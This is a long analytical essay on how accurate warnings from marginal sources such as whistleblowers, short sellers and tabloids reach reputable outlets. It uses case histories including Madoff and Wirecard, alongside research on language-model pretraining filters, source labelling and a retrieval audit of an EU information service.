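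Still, reading the 15,000 tips from ordinary senders would take 60 people a year at one working day per tip, and only 11% of all tips were mainly about companies' disclosures and accounts. An encyclopedia editor has no such staff and no power to demand documents, which is a fair reason not to accept such accusations directly.

### Short sellers' accusations

A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Unlike most people who send tips, short sellers lose money if investors decide they are wrong. But they profit whenever the price falls, and a false accusation can make it fall. The threat of a lawsuit or an investigation discourages some false claims, and probably some true ones.

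Short sellers were right about Wirecard, a German payments company, but well-known successes are a poor guide to their accuracy because they leave out false accusations. The same is true of the 22 frauds, 14.5% of the total, that short sellers exposed in the American study. If short sellers had publicly accused 30 large companies in those years and been right about 22, their success rate would be 73%, but if they had accused 300, it would be 7%.

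Even a complete list of short sellers' public accusations would not show how accurate the accusations are. Some of the accused companies that never faced charges might have committed fraud that stayed hidden, as two-thirds of frauds do, so some accusations that appear mistaken might be true.

### How long fraud lasts

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body, surveys its members every two years about frauds they investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Most involved people stealing or misusing their employers' resources, and only 6% involved false financial statements.

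The typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. A third lasted six months or less, and 5% lasted more than five years. False financial statements took longer to detect, with a median of 24 months, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with 8 for those by ordinary employees. Tips led to 43% of detections, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud typically detected it after 11 months, and those without one after 17.

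In this survey, a fraud counts as detected once investigators or the organisation find out about it, and the information often goes no further. Somebody alerted the media in only 1% of cases. Reporters can learn about others from the courts, since organisations referred 54% of cases to law enforcement. Of the organisations that didn't, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. A company's investigators may therefore have confirmed a claim that no newspaper has reported.

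Knowing about fraud early doesn't seem to lead employees to expose it early either. In the study of large American companies, frauds exposed by employees had typically run for 1.4 years, compared with 1.2 years for those exposed by outsiders and employees combined and 1.9 years for those exposed by the SEC.

These medians cover only frauds that were discovered. If two-thirds of frauds at large companies never come out, the median time to exposure for all of them has no finite value, because more than half are never exposed.

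## Case histories from whistleblowing and journalism

Unlike estimates of how much fraud stays hidden, a case history can explain why people ignored a correct warning for years. It often records who received the warning, what they did with it and what finally changed their minds. It also gives dates, so we can measure the delay.

Because of survivorship bias, a handful of famous cases can't show how often true information moves from marginal sources to reputable ones, or how long that usually takes. In one of the five cases, Facebook banned a claim about the origin of COVID-19 that nobody has yet shown to be true or false.

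### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, to learn how the disease progresses untreated. The men believed they were getting free medical care. As *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out, the project was not secret, and the researchers published updates in medical journals. The earliest paper in an archive list from the National Library of Medicine dates from 1936 and has "Untreated syphilis" in its title. White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, notes that tables in the published papers list the men who received some treatment, including penicillin.

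In 1965 Peter Buxtun began tracking venereal disease cases for the US Public Health Service in San Francisco. The following year he overheard colleagues talking about the Tuskegee syphilis study, according to Alabama Daily News. An obituary from Alabama Public Radio (2024) describes what happened next. Buxtun wrote to CDC officials in 1966, and in 1967 they summoned him to Atlanta and reprimanded him for impertinence. Officials repeatedly refused to treat the men. He left for law school, and in 1972 he gave documents to Edith Lederer, an Associated Press reporter he knew. She passed them to her colleague Jean Heller, whose story appeared on 25 July 1972. The study soon ended. The government's Tuskegee Syphilis Study Ad Hoc Advisory Panel (1973) found in its *Report on Charge I* the following April that the study had been ethically unjustified from the start.

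The officials who decided whether Buxtun was right were defending their own agency's study. Asking other doctors might not have helped him. In a 2022 speech quoted by The Standard, the CDC official Ted Pestorius said the American medical community had "completely accepted" the study. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* reports that very few of Buxtun's colleagues saw anything wrong with it.

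By the time Buxtun complained, the basic facts had been in reputable journals for thirty years, but without the judgment that they were a scandal. An encyclopedia article written from the medical literature in 1970 could have described the study accurately without giving readers any reason to object to it. The lag in migration would be zero if measured by when the facts first appeared in print, but about six years if measured by when the judgment did.

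Published papers alone were enough to reach that judgment about other studies. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a well-known physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, published an article on unethical research in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, he had reviewed 100 consecutive articles from a single excellent journal and found 12 that raised serious ethical concerns. Beecher had the standing to publish such criticism in a leading journal, while Buxtun had worked for the Service for about a year.

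Buxtun made his complaint in letters and meetings inside a government agency, so there was no blog post or pamphlet for an encyclopedia to cite. Admitting marginal sources would therefore not have brought the complaint to light any sooner.

### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a respected Wall Street brokerage. He also managed billions of dollars for investors in what turned out to be a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. Harry Markopolos, an analyst at a competing firm, told Congress in 2009 that he suspected fraud within five minutes of reading about Madoff's strategy and spent about four hours on the mathematics to prove it (House Committee on Financial Services, *Assessing the Madoff Ponzi Scheme and Regulatory Failures*, 2009).

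His case rested on public information. Madoff said he bought shares in large companies and limited both gains and losses with options, which are rights to buy or sell at a set price. One fund he managed had lost money in only 4 of 139 months. If a fund with this strategy had a 20% chance of losing money each month, independent of other months, the chance of so few losing months would be about one in 450 million.

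The options were even harder to explain. Markopolos saw from figures in the *Wall Street Journal* that Madoff would have needed several times as many contracts as existed. Madoff's funds claimed to trade almost entirely in private deals off the exchanges. But in emails that the SEC found in 2004, employees of a firm that had invested with him worked out that nobody could plausibly have been on the other side of so many private deals. Together, these findings suggest that he wasn't trading the options at all.

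Markopolos first sent his analysis to the SEC in May 2000, when by his estimate the scheme held $3–7 billion. He sent a second version in 2001 and a third, with about 30 warning signs, in late 2005, when he put the figure at $30 billion. He wrote again in 2007 and 2008.

The press took up a milder version of the claim within a year. On 1 May 2001 the trade publication MAR/Hedge printed Institutional Investor's *Madoff Tops Charts; Skeptics Ask How* (2001), in which more than a dozen unnamed professionals wondered how Madoff's returns could be so steady. Six days later the financial weekly *Barron's* published a similar article by Arvedlund, *Don't Ask, Don't Tell*. Both articles suggested that Madoff might be using profits from his brokerage to smooth the fund's returns, but neither suggested that he might not be trading. A careful reader would have thought him secretive, and perhaps guilty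 of exploiting his knowledge of customers' orders, but would not have learned that he was paying earlier investors with newer investors' money.

The two articles were also less independent than they looked. Markopolos testified that Michael Ocrant, who wrote the first, was a member of his team, and Arvedlund cited Ocrant's article in the second. But she also consulted three options specialists at investment banks, who couldn't explain the returns either.

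The SEC did investigate Madoff, but badly. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) gives the findings of the agency's inspector general. From 1992 onwards, the SEC received six substantive complaints and conducted two investigations and three examinations, but its staff never verified Madoff's trades through an independent party. In 1992, they wanted records from the clearing house that tracked share ownership, but got them from Madoff instead. During one later examination, staff drafted a letter asking for independent trading data but didn't send it because the data would have taken too long to review. During another, the institution that Madoff said handled his trades replied that his account showed no activity, and nobody followed up.

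SEC staff also knew about the press reports. In April 2005 two of the examiners, Nee and Ostrow, exchanged emails about Arvedlund's four-year-old article (*Article in Barron's*, 2005). The doubts had therefore reached a reputable publication and the officials responsible for acting on them, but the scheme continued for more than three years afterward.

According to International Business Times, three SEC employees discounted Markopolos's 2005 submission because he was a competitor of Madoff's, not an employee or investor. They were in effect practising source exclusion. A competitor's motives are a good reason to check what he says, but Markopolos's argument didn't require anyone to trust him, because the number of options in existence was in the newspaper.

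The failed investigations made things worse, because Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined his firm, and Kotz found that this reassured some of them. Meanwhile, several private firms with no power to demand documents had looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest with him. They were right, but they had no reason to publish their conclusions.

Markopolos also spent three years corresponding with John Wilke, an investigative reporter at the *Wall Street Journal*, which never ran the story, for reasons that are unclear. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Wilke Was Itching to Go After the Madoff Story* (2009), an unnamed colleague said that Wilke was keen but that editors had assigned him other work after staff cuts. The newspaper called the statements "materially wrong", and the magazine withdrew its suggestion that the *Journal*'s complicated editorial structure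 was to blame.

Madoff's fraud came to light when he confessed to his sons, after investors wanted their money back during the financial crisis and he ran out of cash. Federal agents arrested him on 11 December 2008, eight years and seven months after Markopolos's first submission. By then the scheme had reached $50 billion on paper, much of it invented profit. Markopolos thought it could have grown to $100 billion without the crisis, so the lag could easily have been longer.

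### Wirecard

Buxtun and Markopolos warned officials privately, but many of Wirecard's critics published their warnings, so a rule against marginal sources could exclude them. Wirecard was a German company that processed card payments. Early critics argued that it handled more payments for gambling and pornography than it admitted, which would explain its high profit margins. According to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*, Wirecard blamed the critics for a fall in its share price, and BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, investigated them. Courts convicted two of the critics of market manipulation.

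In 2015 Dan McCrum began a series called "House of Wirecard" on a *Financial Times* blog. Whether doubts about Wirecard had then reached a reputable source depends on whether a newspaper's blog counts as one. *Der Spiegel* (2016) called McCrum a blogger and said the series had fed investors' mistrust.

On 24 February 2016 a new website called Zatarra Research published a 101-page report accusing Wirecard of fraud, corruption and money laundering. Its anonymous authors were two British short sellers, Matthew Earl and Fraser Perring, who stood to gain if Wirecard's share price fell. Wirecard denied everything, and BaFin investigated Zatarra for market manipulation, according to a timeline from the Financial Times (2020). Focus Malaysia's *Germany's long, lonely campaign* describes an email of 1 April 2016 in which Wirecard's lawyers asked BaFin whether it was acting against short sellers and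 called the matter "very urgent". Officials may also have felt they had already dealt with the subject, since Munich prosecutors had earlier spent two years investigating money laundering at Wirecard and found no wrongdoing.

By early 2019 the *Financial Times* was publishing detailed allegations of fraud in Wirecard's Asian business. In February, Rappler reports, police raided Wirecard's Singapore offices, while prosecutors in Munich opened an investigation into a *Financial Times* journalist. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares. Fabio De Masi, who sat on the German parliament's inquiry into the affair, told Deutsche Welle's *Wirecard* (2022) that the ban rested on a "wild conspiracy theory" that the news agency Bloomberg had plotted to blackmail the company. If he is right, officials believed a false story that suited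 a respected company after dismissing accurate reporting because of its source.

In October 2019 Wirecard hired the accounting firm KPMG to answer the newspaper's allegations. Jakubeit (2021) recounts in *The Wirecard scandal and the role of Bafin* that KPMG instead raised serious doubts about whether large parts of the profits for 2016 to 2018 existed. In June 2020 Wirecard's regular auditor, EY, announced that €1.9 billion was missing, about a quarter of the company's balance sheet. Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June, four years and four months after the Zatarra report. The missing money confirmed that the accounts were false, but it did not confirm every accusation in Zatarra's 101 pages, some of which concerned other offences.

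Excluding Wirecard's critics left an encyclopedia with errors as well as gaps. The company's accounts were official documents, and they showed profits more than quadrupling between 2013 and 2018. Until the *Financial Times* took up the story, a tool limited to official filings and regulators' statements would have presented those profits as fact and mentioned the critics mainly as suspects. Even in 2019 it would have left out the newspaper's reporting.

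BaFin had reason to be suspicious of short sellers, but it was wrong to investigate the accusers so much more energetically than the accusation. The banks that supposedly held Wirecard's €1.9 billion could confirm whether it existed, whatever the accusers' motives. As with Madoff's trades, the best evidence came from third parties, and years passed before anyone checked with them properly.

### John Edwards and the *National Enquirer*

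The *National Enquirer* is an American supermarket tabloid that pays its sources. On 22 October 2007 it alleged that John Edwards, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for president, was having an affair. Edwards called the story "false" and "ridiculous" (Martelle, 2008, *ABC News*). According to BuzzFeed News' *John Edwards' Fall, As Told By The National Enquirer*, the tabloid reported on 31 December that the woman, Rielle Hunter, was pregnant, and on 6 August 2008 it published a photograph of Edwards with a baby. Two days later he admitted the affair on ABC television, 291 days after the first story and after the primaries were over.

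A blog at the *Los Angeles Times* had reported Edwards's denial in October 2007, so the allegation appeared on a reputable newspaper's website almost at once. But a reader who trusted the newspaper would probably have concluded it was false. The established press largely ignored the story for most of the next ten months, partly because many journalists looked down on the paper that broke it, according to Huffington Post's *National Enquirer Vindicated — And Validated — By MSM Embrace Of Edwards Scoop* (2008). The Week's *John Edwards* collected explanations from the time. One blogger blamed bias in favour of Democrats, and another writer advised readers to "consider the source".

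There were better reasons for doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *National Enquirer alleges John Edwards affair; blogosphere readies salt shaker* (July 2008) pointed out that the tabloid had produced no quotes, photographs or eyewitness accounts of a meeting it described at a Beverly Hills hotel. A former Edwards aide also claimed to be the baby's father. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was due to the *Enquirer*'s reputation and how much to the weakness of its published evidence. Edwards confessed two days after the photograph appeared, which suggests that the evidence mattered a good deal.

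Edwards's confession was partly false, because he denied that the child was his and only later acknowledged that she was. In August 2008, an editor who accepted ABC's report and rejected the *Enquirer*'s would have been right about the affair but could still have been misled about who the father was.

The *Enquirer* has also published false stories. The Stanford Review notes that people often sue it for libel, and that $20,000 in payments to sources led it to publish a false report about Elizabeth Smart, a teenager whose kidnapping was national news. In 2016 the *Enquirer* ran a story linking the father of Ted Cruz, then a presidential candidate, to the man who killed John F. Kennedy. The paper's former publisher, David Pecker, testified in 2024 that his staff had made the story up. Readers who had learned from the Edwards affair to trust the *Enquirer* about politicians would have believed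 the Cruz story too.

Nobody seems to have counted how many of the *Enquirer*'s accusations were true, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose it made 50 serious accusations, 20 of them true, and the established press confirmed 15 of those within a year. An encyclopedia that repeated all 50 would have those 15 truths sooner and 5 more that it would otherwise still lack after a year, but it would also publish 30 false accusations against real people. Even if 80% of the accusations were true, it would publish 10 false ones.

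Reporters could instead treat the story as a tip and look for hotel staff, photographs and records without repeating the *Enquirer*'s claims. The encyclopedia's editors couldn't do that work, so it was reasonable for them to exclude the tabloid as long as somebody else was checking the story, but few reporters seem to have been checking it for much of those ten months.

### Facebook and the origin of COVID-19

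On 8 February 2021 Facebook announced that it would remove posts claiming that COVID-19 was "man-made or manufactured". Rosen's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), a company post that Facebook kept updating, records the decision. The company had consulted WHO and other health bodies and described the claim as "debunked". It said it might also remove accounts and groups that repeatedly shared the claim.

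Facebook withdrew the rule on 26 May, 107 days later, citing "ongoing investigations" into the virus's origin and advice from public health experts. On the same day, President Biden announced that he had ordered US intelligence agencies to investigate the origin, as Fortune (2021) reports. Nobody had proved in the meantime that the virus was man-made. Facebook changed its rule because the claim had become respectable enough to discuss.

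Facebook banned a claim about where the virus came from rather than a source, but the reasoning was similar, because it relied on what reputable bodies said and did not weigh the evidence in each post. Even if the claim is false, Facebook was wrong to call it debunked in February 2021, because that overstated what investigators knew.

News reports also blurred the claim that the virus was man-made with the claim that it escaped from a laboratory. A natural virus could escape from a laboratory that was studying it. KSL reports that the intelligence agencies were considering a possible laboratory accident, which would include such an escape. Evidence of an accident would therefore not show that the posts Facebook removed were right. Because the origin of the virus is still in dispute, the reversal cannot yet be counted as a vindication of marginal sources.

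Facebook's February announcement also listed three claims about vaccines: that they don't work, that they are toxic or cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than getting vaccinated. Researchers had tested those claims in studies of very large numbers of people and found them false. The same rule therefore removed claims known to be false and blocked discussion of a question that was still open. Facebook said it had removed more than 16 million pieces of content for breaking its rules on COVID-19 and vaccines, but that total doesn't show how many were about the virus's origin.

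### Lags and obstacles

Each lag in the table starts from the first dated warning described above that came from outside the established press. This is cautious for Madoff and Wirecard, because the SEC received a complaint in 1992 that led to Madoff, and Wirecard had critics before Zatarra.

| Case | Warning | First reputable report | Confirmation | Lag to confirmation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
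| Tuskegee | 1966 | Results from 1936, scandal in July 1972 | April 1973 | 6 to 7 years | Officials judged complaints about their own agency's study |
| Madoff | May 2000 | Doubts in May 2001, fraud in December 2008 | December 2008 | 8 years 7 months | Investigators never checked his trades with a third party |
| Wirecard | February 2016 | 2015 if a newspaper's blog counts, otherwise by early 2019 | June 2020 | 4 years 4 months | The regulator pursued the critics |
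| Edwards | October 2007 | Denial in October 2007, admission in August 2008 | August 2008 | 9½ months | A distrusted tabloid had published little proof |
| COVID-19 as man-made | Early in the pandemic | Open to debate by May 2021 | None | Unknown; Facebook's ban lasted 107 days | Facebook treated an open question as settled |

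## Experiments with filtered training data

Regulators had to decide whether to believe particular people about Madoff and Wirecard. Companies that train language models use software to filter billions of web pages, and nobody reads most of the pages it removes. But researchers can compare a model trained with those pages to one trained without them.

### How pretraining filters work

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Developers usually start with simple rules that remove pages that are in the wrong language, are very short or very long, or have too much repetition or too many symbols. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented model, such rules removed 76% of its pool of pages, and a test for English removed another 2.5%. *FinerWeb-10BT* (Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter, 2025) describes a rule that removes any page on which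 at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters. This rule could remove a list of names and dates even if every entry were correct.

Many developers then use a classifier, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) explains. They collect a small set of text they consider good and train the classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier scores every page, and the developers keep the highest-scoring ones. The good text is often Wikipedia or books, but for DCLM-Baseline, the strict filter that kept 2.1% of a web sample, it was a collection of instructions with answers and a set of explanations from the forum site Reddit. The examples of good writing used to train a filter can therefore come from a marginal source.

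Developers don't check whether a page is true at any of these steps. The filter in *CuraWeb* (2026) cut a collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion by scoring writing, coherence, completeness and safety, which the paper calls "surface-level text quality". Such a filter can keep a false page that is fluent and remove an accurate one that is badly written. A classifier trained on the pages that Wikipedia cites comes closer to source exclusion, but it still scores a page by its words rather than by the site's record of accuracy.

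Classifiers don't always agree with people about quality either. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tested two popular classifiers on a small set of difficult pages that staff had labelled good or bad, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. DCLM's classifier had a 65% chance of ranking a good page above a bad one, and FineWeb-Edu's had a 52% chance, barely better than random. Reflection AI's own classifier scored 91%, but the company had also chosen the test.

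### What the filters remove

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied whose web pages filters removed. They found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, used that page to work out who ran each site and where, and applied ten filters to another page from the same site. Developers had used these filters for models such as GPT-3 and LLaMA, and some, including a set of rules on length and repetition, are still common.

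One common set of filtering rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, although Lucy and colleagues had expected organisations to do better because organisations can afford editors. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals even among sites on the same subject, partly because organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Encyclopedia editors, by contrast, would usually exclude the personal site first.

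The subject of a site mattered more. The same rules removed 47% of pages from one group of fashion sites, but only 19% from legal sites and 19% from a group of sites that described themselves with words such as "blog". A classifier trained on Wikipedia's references penalized the blogs much more. When Lucy and colleagues removed the 10% of all pages that it scored lowest, they removed 21% of the blog pages. When they kept only the 10% that a classifier trained on links from Reddit scored highest, they kept 32% of the pages from news and media sites. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove English pages from East Asia as from Northern Europe. Such filters sometimes mistook foreign names for foreign text.

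Newer filters also change the mix of subjects. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea, 2025) reports that selecting pages for educational value raised the share of Romanian pages about food and dining, while a similar filter lowered it among English pages. Reflection AI found that standard rules would have removed 80–88% of the web text on mathematics, code and science that it chose to keep. It would have lost about 1.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or 13% of its distinct training text.

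*FLUX* (2026) points out that rejecting whole pages also discards good passages on messy pages. Its filter deletes only the poor lines. But the amount of text a filter removes does not measure how much knowledge is lost, because other pages may contain the same facts.

### When unfiltered text wins

Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering helps at all. They took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it:

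| Filter | Text kept |
|---|---|
| At least two occurrences of common words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Limited repetition | 45.3% |
| English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb, which combines these rules with similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline, which adds the removal of duplicates and a classifier | 2.1% |

Mohri and colleagues trained models on each version and on the whole sample, often going through the same text many times. The models had between 15 million and 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They then measured how well each model predicted text from three other collections: filtered web pages, educational pages, and articles written by AI.

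The smallest models did better with filtered text, and more training seemed unlikely to change that for four of the five filters. But from 330 million parameters upwards, models trained for long enough on the whole sample beat those trained on any filtered version. They did so even though the test collections were filtered or synthetic, which should have favoured the models trained on filtered text.

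The strictest filter had left only about 14 million tokens, so the models trained on its output might have had too little text. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased the filtered text to 100 million tokens, but models trained on the whole sample still did better. They also tried adding pages with the words in random order. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on the real text plus twice as much scrambled text than on the real text alone. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", which may help a model connect them.

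Larger collections need much more computing before filtering stops helping. With a 1-billion-parameter model, the whole sample beat RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, but it took about ten passes with 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues estimate that all 240 trillion tokens in their version of Common Crawl would beat RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ operations, around 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. The estimate extends the trend to a collection 24,000 times larger than any they tested, and it does not cover stricter filters.

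Mohri and colleagues make an exception for false text that looks like good text. They expect a model trained on enough pages saying the capital of France is Copenhagen to learn the wrong capital. To measure how common such text is, they had an AI model judge web pages that shared keywords with exam questions. For college biology, an average of 2.67 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.17 contradicted it. But exam answers are well-established facts that many people repeat. By contrast, pages repeating Wirecard's reported profits in 2017 probably outnumbered pages questioning them.

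A simple model in the paper's appendix shows when a filter makes answers more accurate. Let *q* be the share of relevant statements that are correct. Let *r* be the share of false statements that the filter keeps, divided by the share of correct ones that it keeps. After filtering, the chance of a correct answer is

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*]

Suppose 80% of the statements are correct before filtering. If the filter keeps true and false statements at the same rate, the share of correct statements stays at 80%, however much text it removes. If it keeps false statements half as often as true ones, the share rises to 89%. If the false statements are better written and it keeps them twice as often, the share falls to 67%. Developers who filter by style can't tell from the style scores which of these results they will get.

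### When filtering helps

Developers often have more text than they can use for training. In *TBDFILTERING*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. One of their source collections had 4.13 trillion tokens, so a model trained on it alone would have used about 4% of it. Models trained on filtered text did significantly better on eight standard tests than models trained on randomly chosen text. Negoiță and colleagues also got better results on three Romanian tests when they further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on filtered text. Henriksson and colleagues removed low-quality lines and found that small models reached the same score on a common-sense test with up to 25% less text.

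Nait Saada and colleagues confirmed the benefit but questioned the usual explanation, that filtering works by selecting pages that resemble the good text. They trained models with 350 million parameters on enough text to avoid repeating any. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. But with several choices of good text, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting that text, and with two of those choices, they did worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

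This is because the classifier gives high scores to pages that are unlike ordinary web pages, even if they are not typical of the good text. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the classifier measures quality only in a limited sense and that its scores mostly reflect style and subject. A model's higher scores on science questions are therefore weak evidence that the filter selected more truthful pages.

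These results are compatible with Mohri and colleagues' findings. When there is plenty of text, a poor page takes the place of a better one, but when text is scarce, the alternative is often a page the model has already been trained on many times. Reflection AI's experiments fit this explanation. The company divided its English web text into 20 quality levels and repeated the best levels to fill a fixed training budget. The smallest models did best with the top three levels and the largest with the top six, and the company kept nine for its final model. Filters that suit today's training budgets may therefore be too strict for larger ones.

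### Facts that few pages state

An encyclopedia may need only one good source for a fact, but a language model usually needs to see the fact many times. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each question in a trivia quiz. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The counts were rough, since only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked contained relevant information.

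People who could read the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts aren't simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to selected questions. Its accuracy fell sharply on questions that had originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on questions with few, because the model had rarely answered those correctly even with the documents.

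Larger and newer models know more rare facts, but repetition still matters. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) put biographies of 20,000 invented people into ordinary web text and varied how often each appeared. Their very small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. In *LMEnt* (2025), a 1-billion-parameter model learned some facts that appeared only one to ten times, but forgot some that appeared more than 1,000 times.

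Suppose, as an invented example, that a model usually learns a fact if it appears on at least 20 pages, and that a filter keeps one page in ten. A fact on 5,000 pages is safe, because about 500 remain. A fact on 50 pages is probably lost, because only about 5 remain. The model would probably not learn a fact on 5 pages even without the filter. Excluding sources therefore does the most harm to moderately rare facts, and including every marginal source would not help the model learn the rarest ones. Training on the remaining pages several times might let it learn some of the facts it would otherwise miss.

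Migration also helps a model less than it helps an encyclopedia. If one newspaper confirms a blogger's claim, an encyclopedia can cite the article immediately, but a model may not learn the claim from that article alone. It might have learned the claim if the blog posts that repeated it had not been filtered out.

A result from Kandpal and colleagues seems to support the redundancy assumption. They compared five collections of text, including Wikipedia and several large web samples, and found that questions with many relevant documents in one collection usually had many in the others. The rank correlations were 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. But these were trivia questions, mostly about well-known subjects, and they dropped any question for which they found no documents. They therefore left out the facts that would best test the assumption, those that appear in one collection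 but not another.

### Labelling sources instead of removing them

Junk text can also significantly reduce how much knowledge a model can store, according to an experiment with artificial data by Allen-Zhu and Li that Mohri and colleagues cite. Developers could remove the junk, or keep it and tell the model where each page came from.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a simple way to show a model where each document came from. For the first 90% of training, the developer puts the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. For the last 10%, the developer leaves the names out so that the model also works without them. In principle, a model trained this way could learn that some sites are more reliable than others and still learn facts from the less reliable ones.

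In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score that an ordinary model reached on nine tests after 100 billion. Labels for quality or subject made no noticeable difference to the speed of training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) later found that quality scores helped only if they were detailed, and that combining detailed scores with web addresses brought no further gain. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels improved performance on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. That could limit the labels' value for answering factual questions, which are often short.

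These improvements in general ability do not show that a labelled model gives less weight to false claims from unreliable sites or remembers more of the true ones. Source labels are a promising alternative to exclusion, but the case for using them to preserve true claims is still mostly theoretical.

### Removing a whole subject

Some developers filter training data by subject to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. Their experiments test whether a model can recover the removed knowledge from the remaining text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on certain biological topics that people could misuse, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The resulting models, with 6.9 billion parameters, scored about as low as guessing on one kind of test of that knowledge, and their general abilities did not suffer. They could still use the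 information when researchers supplied it with the question, so a model that looks up sources can make up for some of what a filter removed.

The remaining documents did not contain enough for the models to work out the missing knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues were trying to remove every copy of that knowledge, from scientific papers as well as blogs. Source exclusion leaves the reputable copies in place, so models should lose much less knowledge of subjects that reputable sources cover well. The experiment is a better guide to what happens to facts that have no reputable copy.

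Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from training data in two ways. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. When they instead removed medical words and passages from every document, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth. Much of the medical knowledge that remained after the first kind of filtering must therefore have come from passages in documents the filter had kept, such as a remark about a disease in an article on another subject. Knowledge of a widely discussed subject is hard to remove completely, which supports the redundancy assumption for such subjects, but an accusation against a little-known company is far less likely to be mentioned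 in passing.

### Counting the facts that filters remove

The experiments on quality filters mostly measured prediction error or scores on general tests. Neither measures how many true claims a model lost because they appeared only in the removed text. Prediction error is an average over text made up mostly of common words and well-known facts, so a model can forget many rare facts with little effect on it. When Lu and Zhang trained models with less precise arithmetic, prediction error on web text rose by only about 2%, but the models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances of a fact to learn it. General tests have a similar weakness, because examiners tend to ask about established knowledge.

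Researchers already have most of the tools for a direct test. They could collect specific claims from pages that a filter removes and use Kandpal and colleagues' method to find those that no remaining page seems to state. They could then train one model with the removed pages and one without, and ask both about each claim. The hardest part would be finding out which claims were true without relying on the sources the filter kept.

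## Audits of retrieval systems and encyclopedias that restrict their sources

Researchers can test a restriction on sources more easily when a language model looks the sources up than when it learns from them during training, because they can ask the same question with and without the restriction and don't have to train a second model. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers from documents fetched for the question, either from a curated collection or from the open web.

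### A curated collection against the open web

Einarsson and colleagues compared curated sources with web search in 2026 for Evrópuvefur, a government-funded service at the University of Iceland that answers the public's questions about the European Union. The service was preparing to reopen before a referendum on whether Iceland should resume talks on joining. An AI model wrote 287 questions covering the public debate, and Google's Gemini answered each twice. In curated mode, it worked from about 670 articles written by experts and approved by editors. In web mode, it ran its own searches, with instructions to avoid blogs, opinion columns and partisan sites.

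Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, judged 449 of the 574 answers. Some answers had more than one reviewer, so there were 551 evaluations in total.

| | Curated collection | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Factually accurate, all evaluations | 71.0% | 80.7% |
| Factually accurate, if it addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
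| Publishable with minor edits, if it addressed the question | 87% | 72% |
| Reviewed answers with at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |

The difference between 89% and 85% could be due to chance. The curated mode's main weakness was that its articles often didn't cover the question, and the model usually reported this instead of inventing an answer.

By these figures, out of 100 questions, web mode would give about 78 answers that were accurate and to the point, and 14 that were to the point but contained an error. Curated mode would give about 43 and 5. Restricting the sources therefore lost about 35 good answers and prevented about 8 faulty ones. But a faulty answer may do more harm than a missing one, because the reader may never discover the error, whereas a reader who is told that the collection has no answer can look elsewhere.

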